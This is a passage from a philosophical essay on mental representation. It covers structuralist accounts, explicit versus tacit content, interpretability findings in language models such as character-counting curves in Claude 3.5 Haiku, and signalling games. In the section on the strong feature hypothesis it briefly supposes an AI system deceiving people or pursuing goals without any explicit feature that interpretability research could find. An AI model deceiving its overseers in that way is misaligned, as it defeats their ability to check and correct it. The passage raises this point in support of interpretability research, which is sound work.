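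Another answer is to find a relation that we can't scramble. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, proposes order in time. If a room passes through three temperatures, the strip must pass through the three matching shapes in the same order and at the same intervals. Otherwise the strip will at some moment have the wrong shape for the temperature, and the thermostat will respond incorrectly. Every receptor depends on at least this correspondence. Facchin also argues that some receptors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. Facchin agrees with Ramsey that receptors are merely causal relays, and so concludes that meeting the conditions doesn't make something a representation. Morgan is more willing to say that both receptors and structural representations represent, but in a sense that also applies to plants and isn't specifically mental.

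Facchin is right that the thermostat can't work if the strip's shapes come in the wrong order. But if the strip has the right shape at every moment, its shapes must come in the right order, and nothing in the thermostat responds to the order itself. We therefore need a way to tell whether a system uses the relations between its states or only the states themselves.

### Artiga's test and the five definitions

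Artiga thinks structuralists and their critics have been talking past each other, because "using a structural correspondence" can mean several things. An example from Shea shows how easily this happens. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Suppose the pitch of the calls happened to match how high up each predator usually is. The monkeys would gain nothing from this, since they respond to each call separately. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree that the set of calls would not be a structural representation of height. But they think each call on its own is a structural representation, because its presence or absence matches the presence or absence of a predator. They disagree with Shea about which correspondence has to matter, though they agree about what the monkeys do.

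Artiga separates five definitions, each of which adds something to the one before:

1. *Use of states.* There is a structural correspondence, and it helps to explain how the system succeeds by using the separate vehicles.
2. *Use of relations.* The system also succeeds because relations between the vehicles match relations between the things.
3. *Sensitivity to relations.* Some component of the system responds to the relation between the vehicles.
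4. *Richness.* The system performs different mathematical operations on the vehicles, such as adding and averaging.
5. *Offline use.* The system can use the vehicles when current input isn't driving them.

Artiga adapts a test from earlier structuralist work to find out whether a system uses relations. We weaken the correspondence between V and H, while leaving each vehicle matched to its own condition, and see whether the system succeeds less often. If it does, and if strengthening the correspondence makes it succeed more often, that is evidence that the system uses the relations.

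Suppose that a cell in a cricket's ear has two states, on and off, which match the presence and absence of a bat's ultrasound. The cell fires 50 times faster when on, and ultrasound has, say, 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. If V is "fires 50 times faster than" and H is "has 20,000 times the frequency of", the formula for structural correspondence is true. The cell also helps crickets escape, so it meets the definition that requires only that the states be used.

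Now suppose we inject the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when it is on. The cell still comes on for ultrasound and goes off without it. The old relation between the two states no longer holds, but the cricket escapes just as often, because its success never depended on the ratio between the firing rates. The cell therefore fails the test, and Artiga concludes that it doesn't meet the definition that requires the use of relations. The same reasoning applies to many receptors with more than two states. We can describe a light-sensitive cell completely by listing each firing rate, the brightness it matches and the effect it has, without mentioning how the firing rates are related.

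An arrangement of cells can look just like a map without working as one. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One explanation is that cells with nearby receptive fields need strong connections, and short connections use less energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, we could move the cells around without changing what they respond to or what they affect, and the animal would see just as well. By contrast, the place cells are not laid out like a map, but their connections may work like one.

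A honeybee will extend its proboscis, a tube that works like a tongue, in response to an odour that has regularly come with sugar. The bee links a vehicle for the odour to a vehicle for the sugar, and the link is useful because odour and sugar go together in the world. To apply the test, Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees from a nearby nest learn to link pink with nectar, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to link yellow with nectar. Both links are equally strong, but only the link with yellow matches a lasting connection in nature. When the paint disappears, the garden bees can no longer find nectar reliably. So bees do use the relation between the vehicles. But a learned association might be just two connected receptors, which few structuralists would want to call an internal model. Associative learning also probably doesn't meet the definition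 that requires sensitivity to relations, because nothing in the bee needs to detect how strong the connection is.

When a person looks at a yellow circle next to a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape, so the brain must somehow keep track of which colour belongs with which shape. One hypothesis is that cells fire in synchrony when the properties they stand for belong to the same object. Kreiter and Singer recorded from two cells in a monkey's visual area MT and found that they fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed both of their receptive fields, but not when two separate bars did. Other neurons may work as coincidence detectors, which respond when their inputs arrive together. If the hypothesis is right, part of the brain is sensitive to whether the two cells fire in synchrony, and that relation between the cells matches the relation of belonging to one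 object.

This arrangement is still very limited, because synchrony only indicates that two properties go together. Gallistel compares such cases with the numbers on football shirts. If the player who scored and the player who committed a foul both wore number 10, they were the same player. But we learn nothing about the players by adding two shirt numbers or asking which is larger.

Many animals, including bees, find their way back to food by snapshot matching. They store the view from the food's location, compare it with what they currently see, and move to reduce the difference. Suppose a tree took up 12 degrees of a bee's visual field at the food and takes up 5 degrees now. The difference of 7 degrees shrinks as the bee approaches. Researchers disagree about how bees compute the difference. In one model, the bee averages the directions of the landmarks in each view and subtracts one average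 from the other. In any of these models, some component responds to the difference, the bee does worse if the difference doesn't match the distance still to go, and the computation involves several operations. Snapshot matching therefore meets the definition that requires richness, but what the bee currently sees drives the process throughout.

Preplay in place cells happens before the rat has left the starting point, so the rat's current position can't set off the whole sequence. If Shea's supposition about choosing routes is correct, place cells meet all the requirements, including offline use.

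### Is it the structure that matters?

The first two definitions are too weak for the structuralist because they count the cricket's cell and the bee's association as structural representations. The three stricter definitions separate structural representations from simple receptors, but Artiga doubts that structure explains the difference.

The cricket's cell and the rat's place cells both depend on a structural correspondence in a broad sense. Most people consider the cricket's cell a marginal case of representation at best, but nearly everyone considers the place cells a clear case. The correspondence doesn't explain this difference well, because both cases have it. Offline use explains it better, since the cricket's cell lacks it. Apart from these cases, offline use seems to matter because we expect a representation to be able to stand for something that is absent or doesn't exist, and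 behaviour that depends on absent things is especially hard to explain without representations. Morgan similarly thinks that receptors seem so different from models because people have remembering, imagining and planning in mind when they talk about models.

Artiga's second challenge is that the added requirements don't naturally go together. A circadian clock can keep good time for days without light, so a very simple receptor can work offline. Synchrony involves sensitivity to relations without richness. If a system can so easily have one of these features without the others, a concept that combines them may not pick out a real kind of thing, as scientists would want it to.

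I think the structuralist's best reply starts from Artiga's own test, which shows that the cricket and the rat don't share the property that matters. Both have a structural correspondence, but only the rat gains anything from a match between relations. The structuralist can add that offline use alone would not help the rat. If its place cells fired in a random order before each run, they would be just as active without current input, but the rat would learn nothing about the route. Preplay is useful because the links between cells match the layout of the surroundings. Artiga accepts that offline reasoning probably needs some structural correspondence and that the correspondence helps to explain success, but denies that this is what makes a state a representation. Yet a stand-in's job is to let a system get things right about something it isn't in contact with, and the place cells can do that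 job because of the structure.

This reply is convincing about the rat, but it doesn't show that structure is enough in general. The bee's association uses a relation and the circadian clock can run offline, but few people are persuaded that either involves an internal model. The place cells are persuasive because they both use a relation and can run offline. A structuralist who accepts this can still say that the clearest kind of representation needs an internal model, but has to give up the claim that using a structure is what makes something a representation.

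### A language model that counts characters

Researchers can study such structures more closely in artificial networks, because they can read and change every activation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line will end. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of numbers standing for *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To predict a line break, it must compute how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

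In one test passage, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the last line had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and its full stop, so the correct prediction was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also wrapped a large body of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

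Gurnee and colleagues found ten features (directions in activation space) that track the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. They compare the features to the place cells of an animal on a straight track. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation.

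A linear probe could also predict the count, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. From the probe alone, one might have concluded that the network stores the count as a distance along a single direction. The curve has advantages over a straight line because it keeps neighbouring counts distinct without needing enormous activations for the high ones, and because the network can rotate it.

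The rotation happens in *attention heads*, components that compare the current token with earlier ones and pass information between them. The network has a similar curve for the width of the line, and certain heads rotate the two curves so that the point for each count lines up with the point for a slightly greater width. This raises the highest cosine similarity between points on the two curves from about 0.25 to nearly 1, the value for vectors that point the same way. Such a head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

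Interventions showed that the network uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues set the activations in these dimensions to zero, the network's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count also changed whether the network predicted a break after the 42 characters.

These interventions changed which count was encoded, whereas Artiga's test requires disturbing the relations between the points while leaving each point matched to its own count. If someone did this by shuffling the 150 points along the curve, separate probes, one for each count, could learn to read the shuffled points as easily as before. But the way the heads work suggests that they would stop working, because a single rotation lines up every count with the right width only if both curves have their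 points in the same order and with similar spacing. In this respect the network is unlike the thermostat with the shuffled strip.

The network therefore very probably meets Artiga's definition that requires the use of relations. It also meets the one that requires sensitivity to relations, since the heads respond to how a count relates to a width. It plausibly meets the richness requirement too, because it adds up token lengths, rotates the curves and combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. It doesn't meet the requirement of offline use, because the text in front of it determines the count throughout, even though it takes account of a word that it hasn't yet produced. By these definitions the case is closest to the bee that matches a snapshot, despite the resemblance to place cells.

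The count can also go wrong. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a point from which it can make sense to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly ones that occur in code. If the curve has the function of tracking the length of the line, this is a good candidate for misrepresentation, and we can describe the error without deciding between rival contents one receptor at a time. The network's estimate of how many characters the line contains is wrong, and this explains the wrong prediction.

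## The view that content must be explicit

On a demanding view of representation, every content must have its own vehicle, a state that later processing can read and combine with other states. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku has its own activations, which other parts of the network read and combine with the width of the line, so it meets this requirement. The frog in philosophers' examples does not, because its cell only triggers a snap of the tongue and nothing combines the firing with any other state.

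### The language of thought

Jerry Fodor, who proposed a causal theory to explain what single symbols mean, also gave the best-known argument that thinking needs symbols. He held that people think in an inner language, in which complex symbols are built from simple ones as English sentences are built from words. On his view, to believe that John loves Mary is to have an inner sentence with that content playing the right role in the mind. The sentence has its effects because of its form, as symbols in a computer do, and one thought leads sensibly to another because the rules for manipulating the forms fit their meanings.

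Fodor's main evidence is that thinking is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order. If each thought were a separate state without parts, like the firing of a receptor, there should be people who can think one and not the other.

It is harder to explain systematic thinking in a network. Suppose a network formed a thought by adding the activation vectors for its parts. Then

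**john** + **loves** + **mary** = **mary** + **loves** + **john**,

and the two thoughts would be the same state. The network could separate them by using one vector for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. But nothing about adding vectors guarantees that a network with one of these vectors also has the other. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar complaint about connectionist networks, which people could train to be systematic but could just as easily train not to be.

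Fodor's motto was "No intentional causation without explicit representation." *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) explains that Fodor applied it only to core cases, where a thought is active and helps to cause something. Steiner objects that even active thoughts depend on background knowledge, which influences them through the connections between neurons without appearing as a symbol. In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Dennett (1988) replied to Fodor that his arguments for an inner language sharpen the account for readers who already accept the rest of it, and that other readers can recast the arguments to suit their own views.

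The argument from systematic thinking is strong for systematic thought, but it gives no reason to deny content to an edge cell in the visual cortex, because nobody claims that the cell's firing is a sentence. To deny content to receptors, someone who demands that content be explicit must also claim that *all* content works the way the content of thoughts does.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit content in a small program

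Dennett's own 1982 definition of explicit content, quoted in *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000), is less demanding. On this definition, information is explicit if there is a physical structure in the right place in the system, the structure has an interpretation, and the system has a mechanism for reading it. Dennett contrasted this with *implicit* content, which follows logically from what is explicit, and with *tacit* content, which is only built into how the system works.

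A short program can contain all three. Its memory has two entries, "Ann > Ben" and "Ben > Cal", where ">" means "is taller than". It answers questions by this procedure:

```
taller(x, y):
    if "x > y" is in memory, answer yes
    for each z such that "x > z" is in memory:
        if taller(z, y) answers yes, answer yes
    otherwise answer no
```

The content that Ann is taller than Ben is explicit, because one entry has that content and the procedure looks it up. The content that Ann is taller than Cal is implicit, because no entry has it but the procedure can derive it by going from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cal. If a hundred people were lined up in order of height, 99 entries comparing neighbours would make the other 4,851 comparisons implicit.

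The tacit content is the general rule that if x is taller than z, and z is taller than y, then x is taller than y. No entry in the memory contains the rule, and the entries don't imply it. The program conforms to it because of the loop in the middle. If we deleted the loop, the memory would be unchanged but the program could no longer compare Ann with Cal. Adding the rule to the memory would not replace the loop, since the program would need another procedure to apply it. If that procedure also had to consult a rule in memory, there would be an infinite regress. Even Fodor therefore allowed some rules to be hardwired.

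Tacit content can also be wrong. Suppose we reuse the program for tennis and let ">" mean "usually beats". Ann usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Cal, but Cal may usually beat Ann. The program will still answer that Ann usually beats Cal, although both its entries are true. So if a representation is an internal state, the program is wrong about the world without containing any state that misrepresents it.

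Chandler proposes that an organism tacitly believes whatever must be true for one of its traits to do its job, provided that no internal state has the function of adjusting the trait according to whether it is true. The frog's strike feeds the frog only if small dark moving things are usually edible. If the cell represents small dark moving things, as Neander thinks, then by Chandler's test the frog tacitly believes that they are food. On Millikan's theory, the cell itself means food. Neander and Millikan therefore disagree partly about whether to assign this content to the cell or to the way the frog is built.

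The idea of tacit content would be useless if it applied to everything. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but it would be silly to say that they tacitly believe those laws. Chandler answers that a planet's motion has no function, so it needs no assumptions to succeed.

### When is information explicit?

Suppose we replace the program's entries with heights: Ann 180 cm, Ben 170 cm, Cal 165 cm. No entry now has the content that Ann is taller than Cal, but the program can derive it with a single comparison, however many people are on the list. For Fodor, the content is not explicit, because no symbol expresses it. Other philosophers think it matters more how easily the program can get at the content.

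David Kirsh asked in 1990 when information is explicit. According to Steiner, Kirsh thought that people are misled by printed words, which have a definite place, keep their meaning when moved, have a definite meaning, and are instantly intelligible to a reader. Only the last of these is a good guide to what happens in a mind. Explicitness, Kirsh wrote, "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". Kirsh required access in *constant time*, which means that the work must not grow with the amount of information in the system. The original program fails this test because it has to go through 99 entries to compare the tallest of a hundred people with the shortest.

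Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin went further and dropped the requirement of a separate vehicle, so the comparison between Ann and Cal could count as explicit in the list of heights. On Steiner's reading, Kirsh seems to keep the requirement. Steiner objects that a test based on ease of access doesn't distinguish what a system could use from what it is using now. A person who knows the capital of France can retrieve it at any time, but that knowledge usually isn't active. The test also wrongly excludes information that is active in one part of the visual system but unavailable to the rest of the brain.

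Steiner proposes instead that a content is explicit when a distinct physical structure is present and its occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure needn't resemble a sentence or occupy one place. If teleosemantics is right about the frog, the frog's cell meets this condition every time it fires, so requiring a separate vehicle doesn't exclude receptors. The further requirement that later processing can combine the vehicle with others does exclude them, and this is the part of the view that the argument from systematic thinking supports.

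### Dennett's chess program

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program had the content "I should get my queen out early."

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. Suppose the program scores moves by how aggressive they are, which suits the middle of the game. Suppose it also considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. Few moves by lesser pieces are aggressive at the start, so the program soon reaches the queen. The assumption that only a queen move will do is implicit in the order of the program's steps. Similarly, a program for diagnosing faults may check the capacitors only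 after verifying the power supply. While it checks them, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if it has stored no record of this.

In another version, the cause lies partly outside the program. Its tactics for controlling the centre of the board are poor, and good opponents respond in ways that force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions to a house that consist only of turns and landmarks. The directions lead to one particular house, but you can only find out which by following them or tracing them on a map.

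The program might also contain an instruction to move the queen early. Cummins argues that even then the program doesn't believe that it should, because it *executes* the instruction without representing it. A belief can serve as a premise in reasoning and can change in response to evidence, whereas the instruction does neither. Similarly, a rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing a rule that it should. Executing an instruction to update the current position does create a representation, however, because it leaves a record of the board that the program can use later.

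Fodor responded that such descriptions don't explain behaviour unless they pick out an internal state that causes it. This seems right about any single move in Cummins's first version, where the program moved its queen because the other moves scored too low. To fix the habit, a programmer would have to change the scoring. But the designer's description captures a pattern across many games that an opponent can exploit. Chandler suggests calling it a tacit desire, on the grounds that bringing out the queen is a function of the program's behaviour. That doesn't fit the story well, because the designer was describing a flaw, and in Cummins's first two versions nobody intended it.

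### Linear decodability as explicitness

Neural network researchers usually substitute *linear decodability* for explicitness, meaning that a weighted sum of activations can recover the information. For example, in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) averaged the language model DeepSeek-V3's activation vectors for sentences with the same syntax, and separately for sentences with the same meaning. Subtracting such an average from a sentence's vector markedly changed that vector's similarity to the vectors of matching sentences. The researchers concluded that the model encodes syntax and meaning at least partly linearly.

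This standard resembles Kirsh's. A unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up linearly decodable information in one step. Other information takes more steps. Suppose units a and b are each 0 or 1, and we want to know whether they differ. Their values determine the answer, but no weighted sum w₁a + w₂b + c is positive exactly when they differ. The sum would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding those two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It would also have to be zero or less for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and adding those gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, a contradiction. If the network computes a third unit, m = ab, it makes the implicit information explicit, because a + b − 2m is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match.

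Linear decodability also shows how a content can have its own vehicle without having its own units. Take two perpendicular directions, d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and an activation made of 2 parts of the first and 3 of the second:

h = 2d₁ + 3d₂ = (3.6, −0.2), h · d₁ = 2, h · d₂ = 3.

Both directions use both units, but a later unit can respond to the amount along either direction without interference from the other. Steiner assumes that nothing could distinguish the vehicles of two contents that share exactly the same neurons, and so excludes such cases. Here the weights of a later unit can distinguish them, so the direction is the better candidate for the vehicle.

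But a later unit that *could* read a direction may not do so. Suppose that u is the row of weights through which a unit in the next layer receives its input, and that u · d = 0. Then for any amount c,

u · (h + cd) = u · h.

If this holds for every later unit, changing the activation's component along d cannot affect the output. A researcher's probe could still read d perfectly, because the researcher chose its weights to fit d. The information is explicit for the researcher, but nothing in the network reads it. Dennett's definition requires a mechanism in the system that reads the structure, and a probe is not part of the system. In Baker and colleagues' terms, linear decodability shows that information is usable, but showing that the network uses it takes further evidence.

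### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith (2024) argues in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that much research has assumed, without saying so, that networks represent everything explicitly. Smith, who worked on the interpretability of language models at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence supports it well. The strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. People often add that each direction has a single meaning that a human can understand on its own. Together, the strong claim and this addition imply that a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. Some researchers have hoped to make AI systems safe by compiling such a list and checking every item.

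Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts that directions could stand for. For instance, it is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of all the breeds. A longer list of directions may also hide how a network combines concepts. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six directions, but a method that looks for more could report nine, one for each coloured shape.

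Some useful variables have no meaning in terms of the network's input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. You can understand the counter only by understanding the loop, not by looking at which inputs make it high.

Smith's other main argument comes from Dennett. Suppose we explain how a system decides where a knight can move by saying that it consults an inner representation of the rule. We then have to explain how it applies that rule, and at some point the explanation must end in processes that work without consulting a further representation. So circuits may be more basic than explicit features, which may be by-products of some circuits. We can learn from a direction that is active for Arabic text how the network encodes its conclusion, but not whether it recognised the alphabet or the grammar.

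AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers one move to another because of a very deep search, the preference must be explicit somewhere, but there may be no state that contains the reasons. This matters for safety because a system could pursue a goal, or deceive people, without explicitly representing the goal or the deception. Bacteria, for example, do much that promotes their own reproduction, but nobody expects them to represent that goal explicitly.

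One reader of the essay said that current methods can't distinguish a network that violates the strong claim from one that satisfies it with directions humans can't interpret. The same reader had found many concepts hard to steer by adding a direction, and took this as weak evidence against the strong claim. Smith agreed that the two possibilities are separate and that a good test is hard to design. If there were one true set of features, a large enough sparse autoencoder ought to settle on it, and Smith knew of no evidence that this happens even in very simple models. Another reader argued that directions should appear wherever a network has to make a yes-or-no decision, because a flat boundary between the two answers has one direction perpendicular to it. That supports the weak claim, since it applies only where there is such a decision. A third insisted that all computation involves representation,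 even if the representation is weak, but did not answer the regress argument.

One reader also wondered whether anyone could build a simple model in which something is only tacit. The program that compares heights is one, and convolutional networks contain another example. They apply the same weights to every part of an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears. No activation stands for that assumption, so no list of directions would include it. Smith has since said that the essay should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. The argument is not a reason to stop searching for individual features. Finding an explicit feature for deception that the network uses would teach researchers something important, but if they find none, they can't conclude that the network won't deceive.

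### Several formats in one transformer

Even explicit content can have different formats. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have several kinds of vehicle. The numbers that identify tokens may be mere labels, so tokens 501 and 502 needn't have anything in common. Directions in activation space carry other contents. Relations between activations can also carry content, if something in the network computes those relations.

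Attention heads compute such relations when they compare tokens. For each token, a head multiplies the activation by learned weights to produce a *query* vector q and a *key* vector k. It then scores every pair of tokens i and j that it compares by

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ.

Suppose the current token has the query (3, 1) and two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 3 and 1. Ignoring a scaling factor, the head converts these into shares of about 0.88 and 0.12, and takes information from the two tokens in that proportion. Each score was implicit in the relation between two vectors and was not contained in either token's activation. The head turned it into a number that affects later computation. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into one vector and have no comparable operation for relating tokens.

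Mallory calls a set of vehicles *analogue* if its structure mirrors a structure in the world, and *structural* only if the system also computes with the relations between the vehicles. Maley rejects the distinction. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* starts with a thermometer. A column of liquid at 74 is literally taller than a column at 73, whereas the digits "74" are just different from "73". A grey photograph does the same in more dimensions, because its brightness varies with brightness in the scene as we move left, right, up or down. Maley thinks maps and other structural representations need nothing beyond this.

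Mallory's account had required a one-to-one match between vehicles and contents. Maley objects that this is too strict, because a thermometer with 101 possible heights can represent a continuous range of temperatures, and different temperatures must then share a height. Mallory concedes this point and now accepts a mapping that preserves order without being one-to-one, but keeps the distinction. We could keep adding dimensions along which a vehicle varies without adding any operation that responds to them.

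The disagreement is partly about what the classification is for. Maley asks what type a representation belongs to and deliberately leaves aside what makes it a representation. The shape of the mapping may be enough to settle its type. But we need Mallory's distinction to know which contents are available to a network, since two networks could have identical activations while only one has a head that compares those activations.

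Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that human language depends on formats richer than a linear one, and that the transformer architecture supports linear formats at best. ("Linear" here refers to the format of the processing, not to linear decodability.) If Klein is right, the variety that Mallory describes still doesn't include the sort of format that Fodor thought human thinking needs.

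### Computation that depends on content

Fodor's inner language needs rules that work whatever the symbols are about. For example, inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A" is reliable for any A and B. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, contrasts this kind of computation with *content-specific* computation, in which a step is reliable only because of what the particular representations mean. Going from "it is a dog" to "it can bark" is content-specific, because the same step would be a mistake for cats.

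The program that compares heights is partly content-specific. Its procedure works for any names, but it depends on what ">" means, which is why it failed at tennis. The frog's link from firing to striking is entirely content-specific, since it helps the frog only because of what usually makes the cell fire. The attention heads that detect the end of a line handle any count and any width, but rotating one curve onto the other would be pointless if the curves stood for something else. So a network can have and combine explicit contents without the general-purpose rules Fodor had in mind.

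Shea thinks that human concepts connect the two kinds of computation. Someone who concludes by elimination that the animal behind the door is a dog can then imagine what it looks like and expect it to bark. The elimination would have worked for any animal, but expecting it to bark depends on what the person has learned about dogs.

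## How richer content could develop from receptors

Unlike the philosophers' frog, a person can work out by elimination that there is a dog behind the door. Nervous systems must somehow have developed this ability from simpler ones like the frog's. The claim that richer content grew from receptors could mean any of three things.

The *historical* claim is that animals had receptors before any had perception, memory or thought. The *constructive* claim is that richer representations consist of receptors plus further mechanisms. The *constitutive* claim is that receptors have the same kind of content as richer states, but less of it.

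The first two claims don't imply the third. Single cells existed before brains, and brains are made of cells, but it doesn't follow that a single cell thinks a little. Bickhard argues in *The Interactivist Model* that a new organisation of processes can have causal powers of its own, and that representation emerges from a particular kind of function. Someone who agrees can accept a complete account of how perception developed from receptors and still deny that receptors represent anything. A liberal can accept all three claims, but needs a separate argument for the third.

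### A signal that starts without meaning

The best-known model of how a signal could acquire content is a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The world is in one of two equally likely states. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players benefit if the receiver chooses act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2. At the start, neither signal is associated with either state.

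Lewis assumed that the players were rational. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, replaced their reasoning with simple reinforcement. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 and 2. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. If the receiver's act succeeds, both players add another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn. Otherwise the urns stay the same.

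Suppose that every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Both signals are then equally likely in either state, so A leaves the probability of state 1 at 0.5 and carries no information. In the first round, the state happens to be 1, the sender happens to draw A, and the receiver happens to draw 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now contains two A balls and one B, while the urn for state 2 still contains one of each. Since the states are equally likely,

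P(state 1 | A) = (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

One lucky success has made A a slightly better sign of state 1. It has also made the receiver more likely to respond to A with act 1, so the same success is more likely next time.

Now suppose that A has led to seven successes in state 1 and one in state 2, and that B has led to seven in state 2 and one in state 1. Each urn contains eight balls of one kind and two of the other, and the probability of state 1 given A is 0.8. To find how much information A carries, we take the shift in the probability of each state, measured in bits as before, and average over the two states:

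0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

B carries the same amount of information. The players now succeed 68 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent at the start. If A eventually occurs only in state 1 and B only in state 2, each signal carries 1 bit, and the players can succeed every time. Skyrms reports a proof that reinforcement in this game leads to such a *signalling system* with probability 1. Which of the two possible systems develops is a matter of chance, since A could just as well have ended up paired with state 2.

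### When does the signal acquire content?

The amount of information a signal carries doesn't depend on whether the signal is useful. If the receiver always chose the wrong act, signal A could still carry a full bit about the state. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) therefore define a second kind of content, functional content. A signal has it only if selection or learning is holding the system at an equilibrium, where neither sender nor receiver would gain by changing strategy alone. Its functional content is the state of the world that makes the response to that signal beneficial, and so helps to keep the signal in use.

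In their example of false content, males signal their quality to females. High-quality males always send a costly signal, and low-quality males sometimes send it too. At the equilibrium they describe, only half of the males that send the signal are of high quality, and females accept half of all the males that send it. The signal still means "high quality", because only matings with high-quality males leave both sides better off than they would be without signalling, so it is false when a low-quality male sends it.

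In the urn game, A has no functional content while the probability is 0.8, because the players are still learning. It comes to mean "state 1" once the system settles. *Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes instead that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which different states get different signals. On this proposal, A already means "state 1" at 0.8, and is false one time in five. Both accounts are consistent with the same urns and the same 0.28 bits, so although the game shows how information grows, we need a theory of content to determine when the signal starts to mean something.

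### What the game explains and what it assumes

The signaling game explains how an arbitrary signal can come to carry information and guide action without anyone intending it. *The flow of information in signaling games* describes how both evolution and learning can produce this result. This makes it more plausible that signals in nature began without prior language or thought, although it doesn't show that any particular signal did.

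The game assumes that the sender already responds differently to the two states, since it has a separate urn for each. In effect, the sender has a receptor from the start, and the game explains how that receptor's output comes to be used. The model also fixes the possible states and acts in advance.

The model also assumes that the players benefit from the same outcomes. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, notes that informative signalling can't last if the players' interests are completely opposed. This is less of a worry for two cells in one animal, but Godfrey-Smith also doubts that neurons in brains like ours clearly fit the model. Finally, it helps that the two states are equally likely. If state 1 occurred 90 per cent of the time, a receiver could succeed 90 per cent of the time by always choosing act 1. Shea and colleagues report that, in evolutionary models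 with unequal probabilities, populations often end up ignoring the signals.

For reinforcement to shape a signal, the signal must also affect what happens. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville imagine a sender whose signal has a by-product, a second signal that always matches the first but never reaches the receiver. The by-product carries as much information about the receiver's act as the first signal does, and a predator might exploit it. But because the by-product doesn't affect the act, that information can't explain why the signalling system arose.

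Skyrms thinks that complex signals also developed gradually. Suppose that one monkey's call indicates a snake or a leopard, and another monkey's call indicates that there is no snake. A third monkey that hears both should do whatever protects it from leopards. It could get this right without reasoning by elimination, by learning a separate response to each pair of calls. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that receivers in the standard models don't understand messages part by part, even when the senders compose them that way. If such a receiver loses the information from one part of a message, it loses the rest too. The paper solves this problem by changing how the receiver learns. For example, one new kind of receiver learns only from the separate parts. As the constructive claim would lead us to expect, adding more signals was not enough without a further mechanism.

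### Improving the inputs

One way to improve on a simple receptor is to give it more than one channel of information. *Mental representation from the bottom up* (Lloyd, 1987) proposes that a device represents something when it changes state because information from a single source has reached it over several channels. In a later book, Lloyd illustrates this with Squint, an imaginary creature that needs to move towards light. Squint has two light sensors whose fields overlap, and it moves forward only when both fire. If each sensor misfires independently one time in a hundred, both misfire together one time in ten thousand.

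The second sensor also makes Squint's response more specific. Either sensor alone would respond to a light anywhere in its own field, but a single light sets off both only if it is where the fields overlap. Lloyd holds that the response represents the single event most probable given that response, which here is a light in the overlap. This allows for error, because two lights, one in each field but both outside the overlap, will also make Squint move forward, although neither is where its internal state indicates a light.

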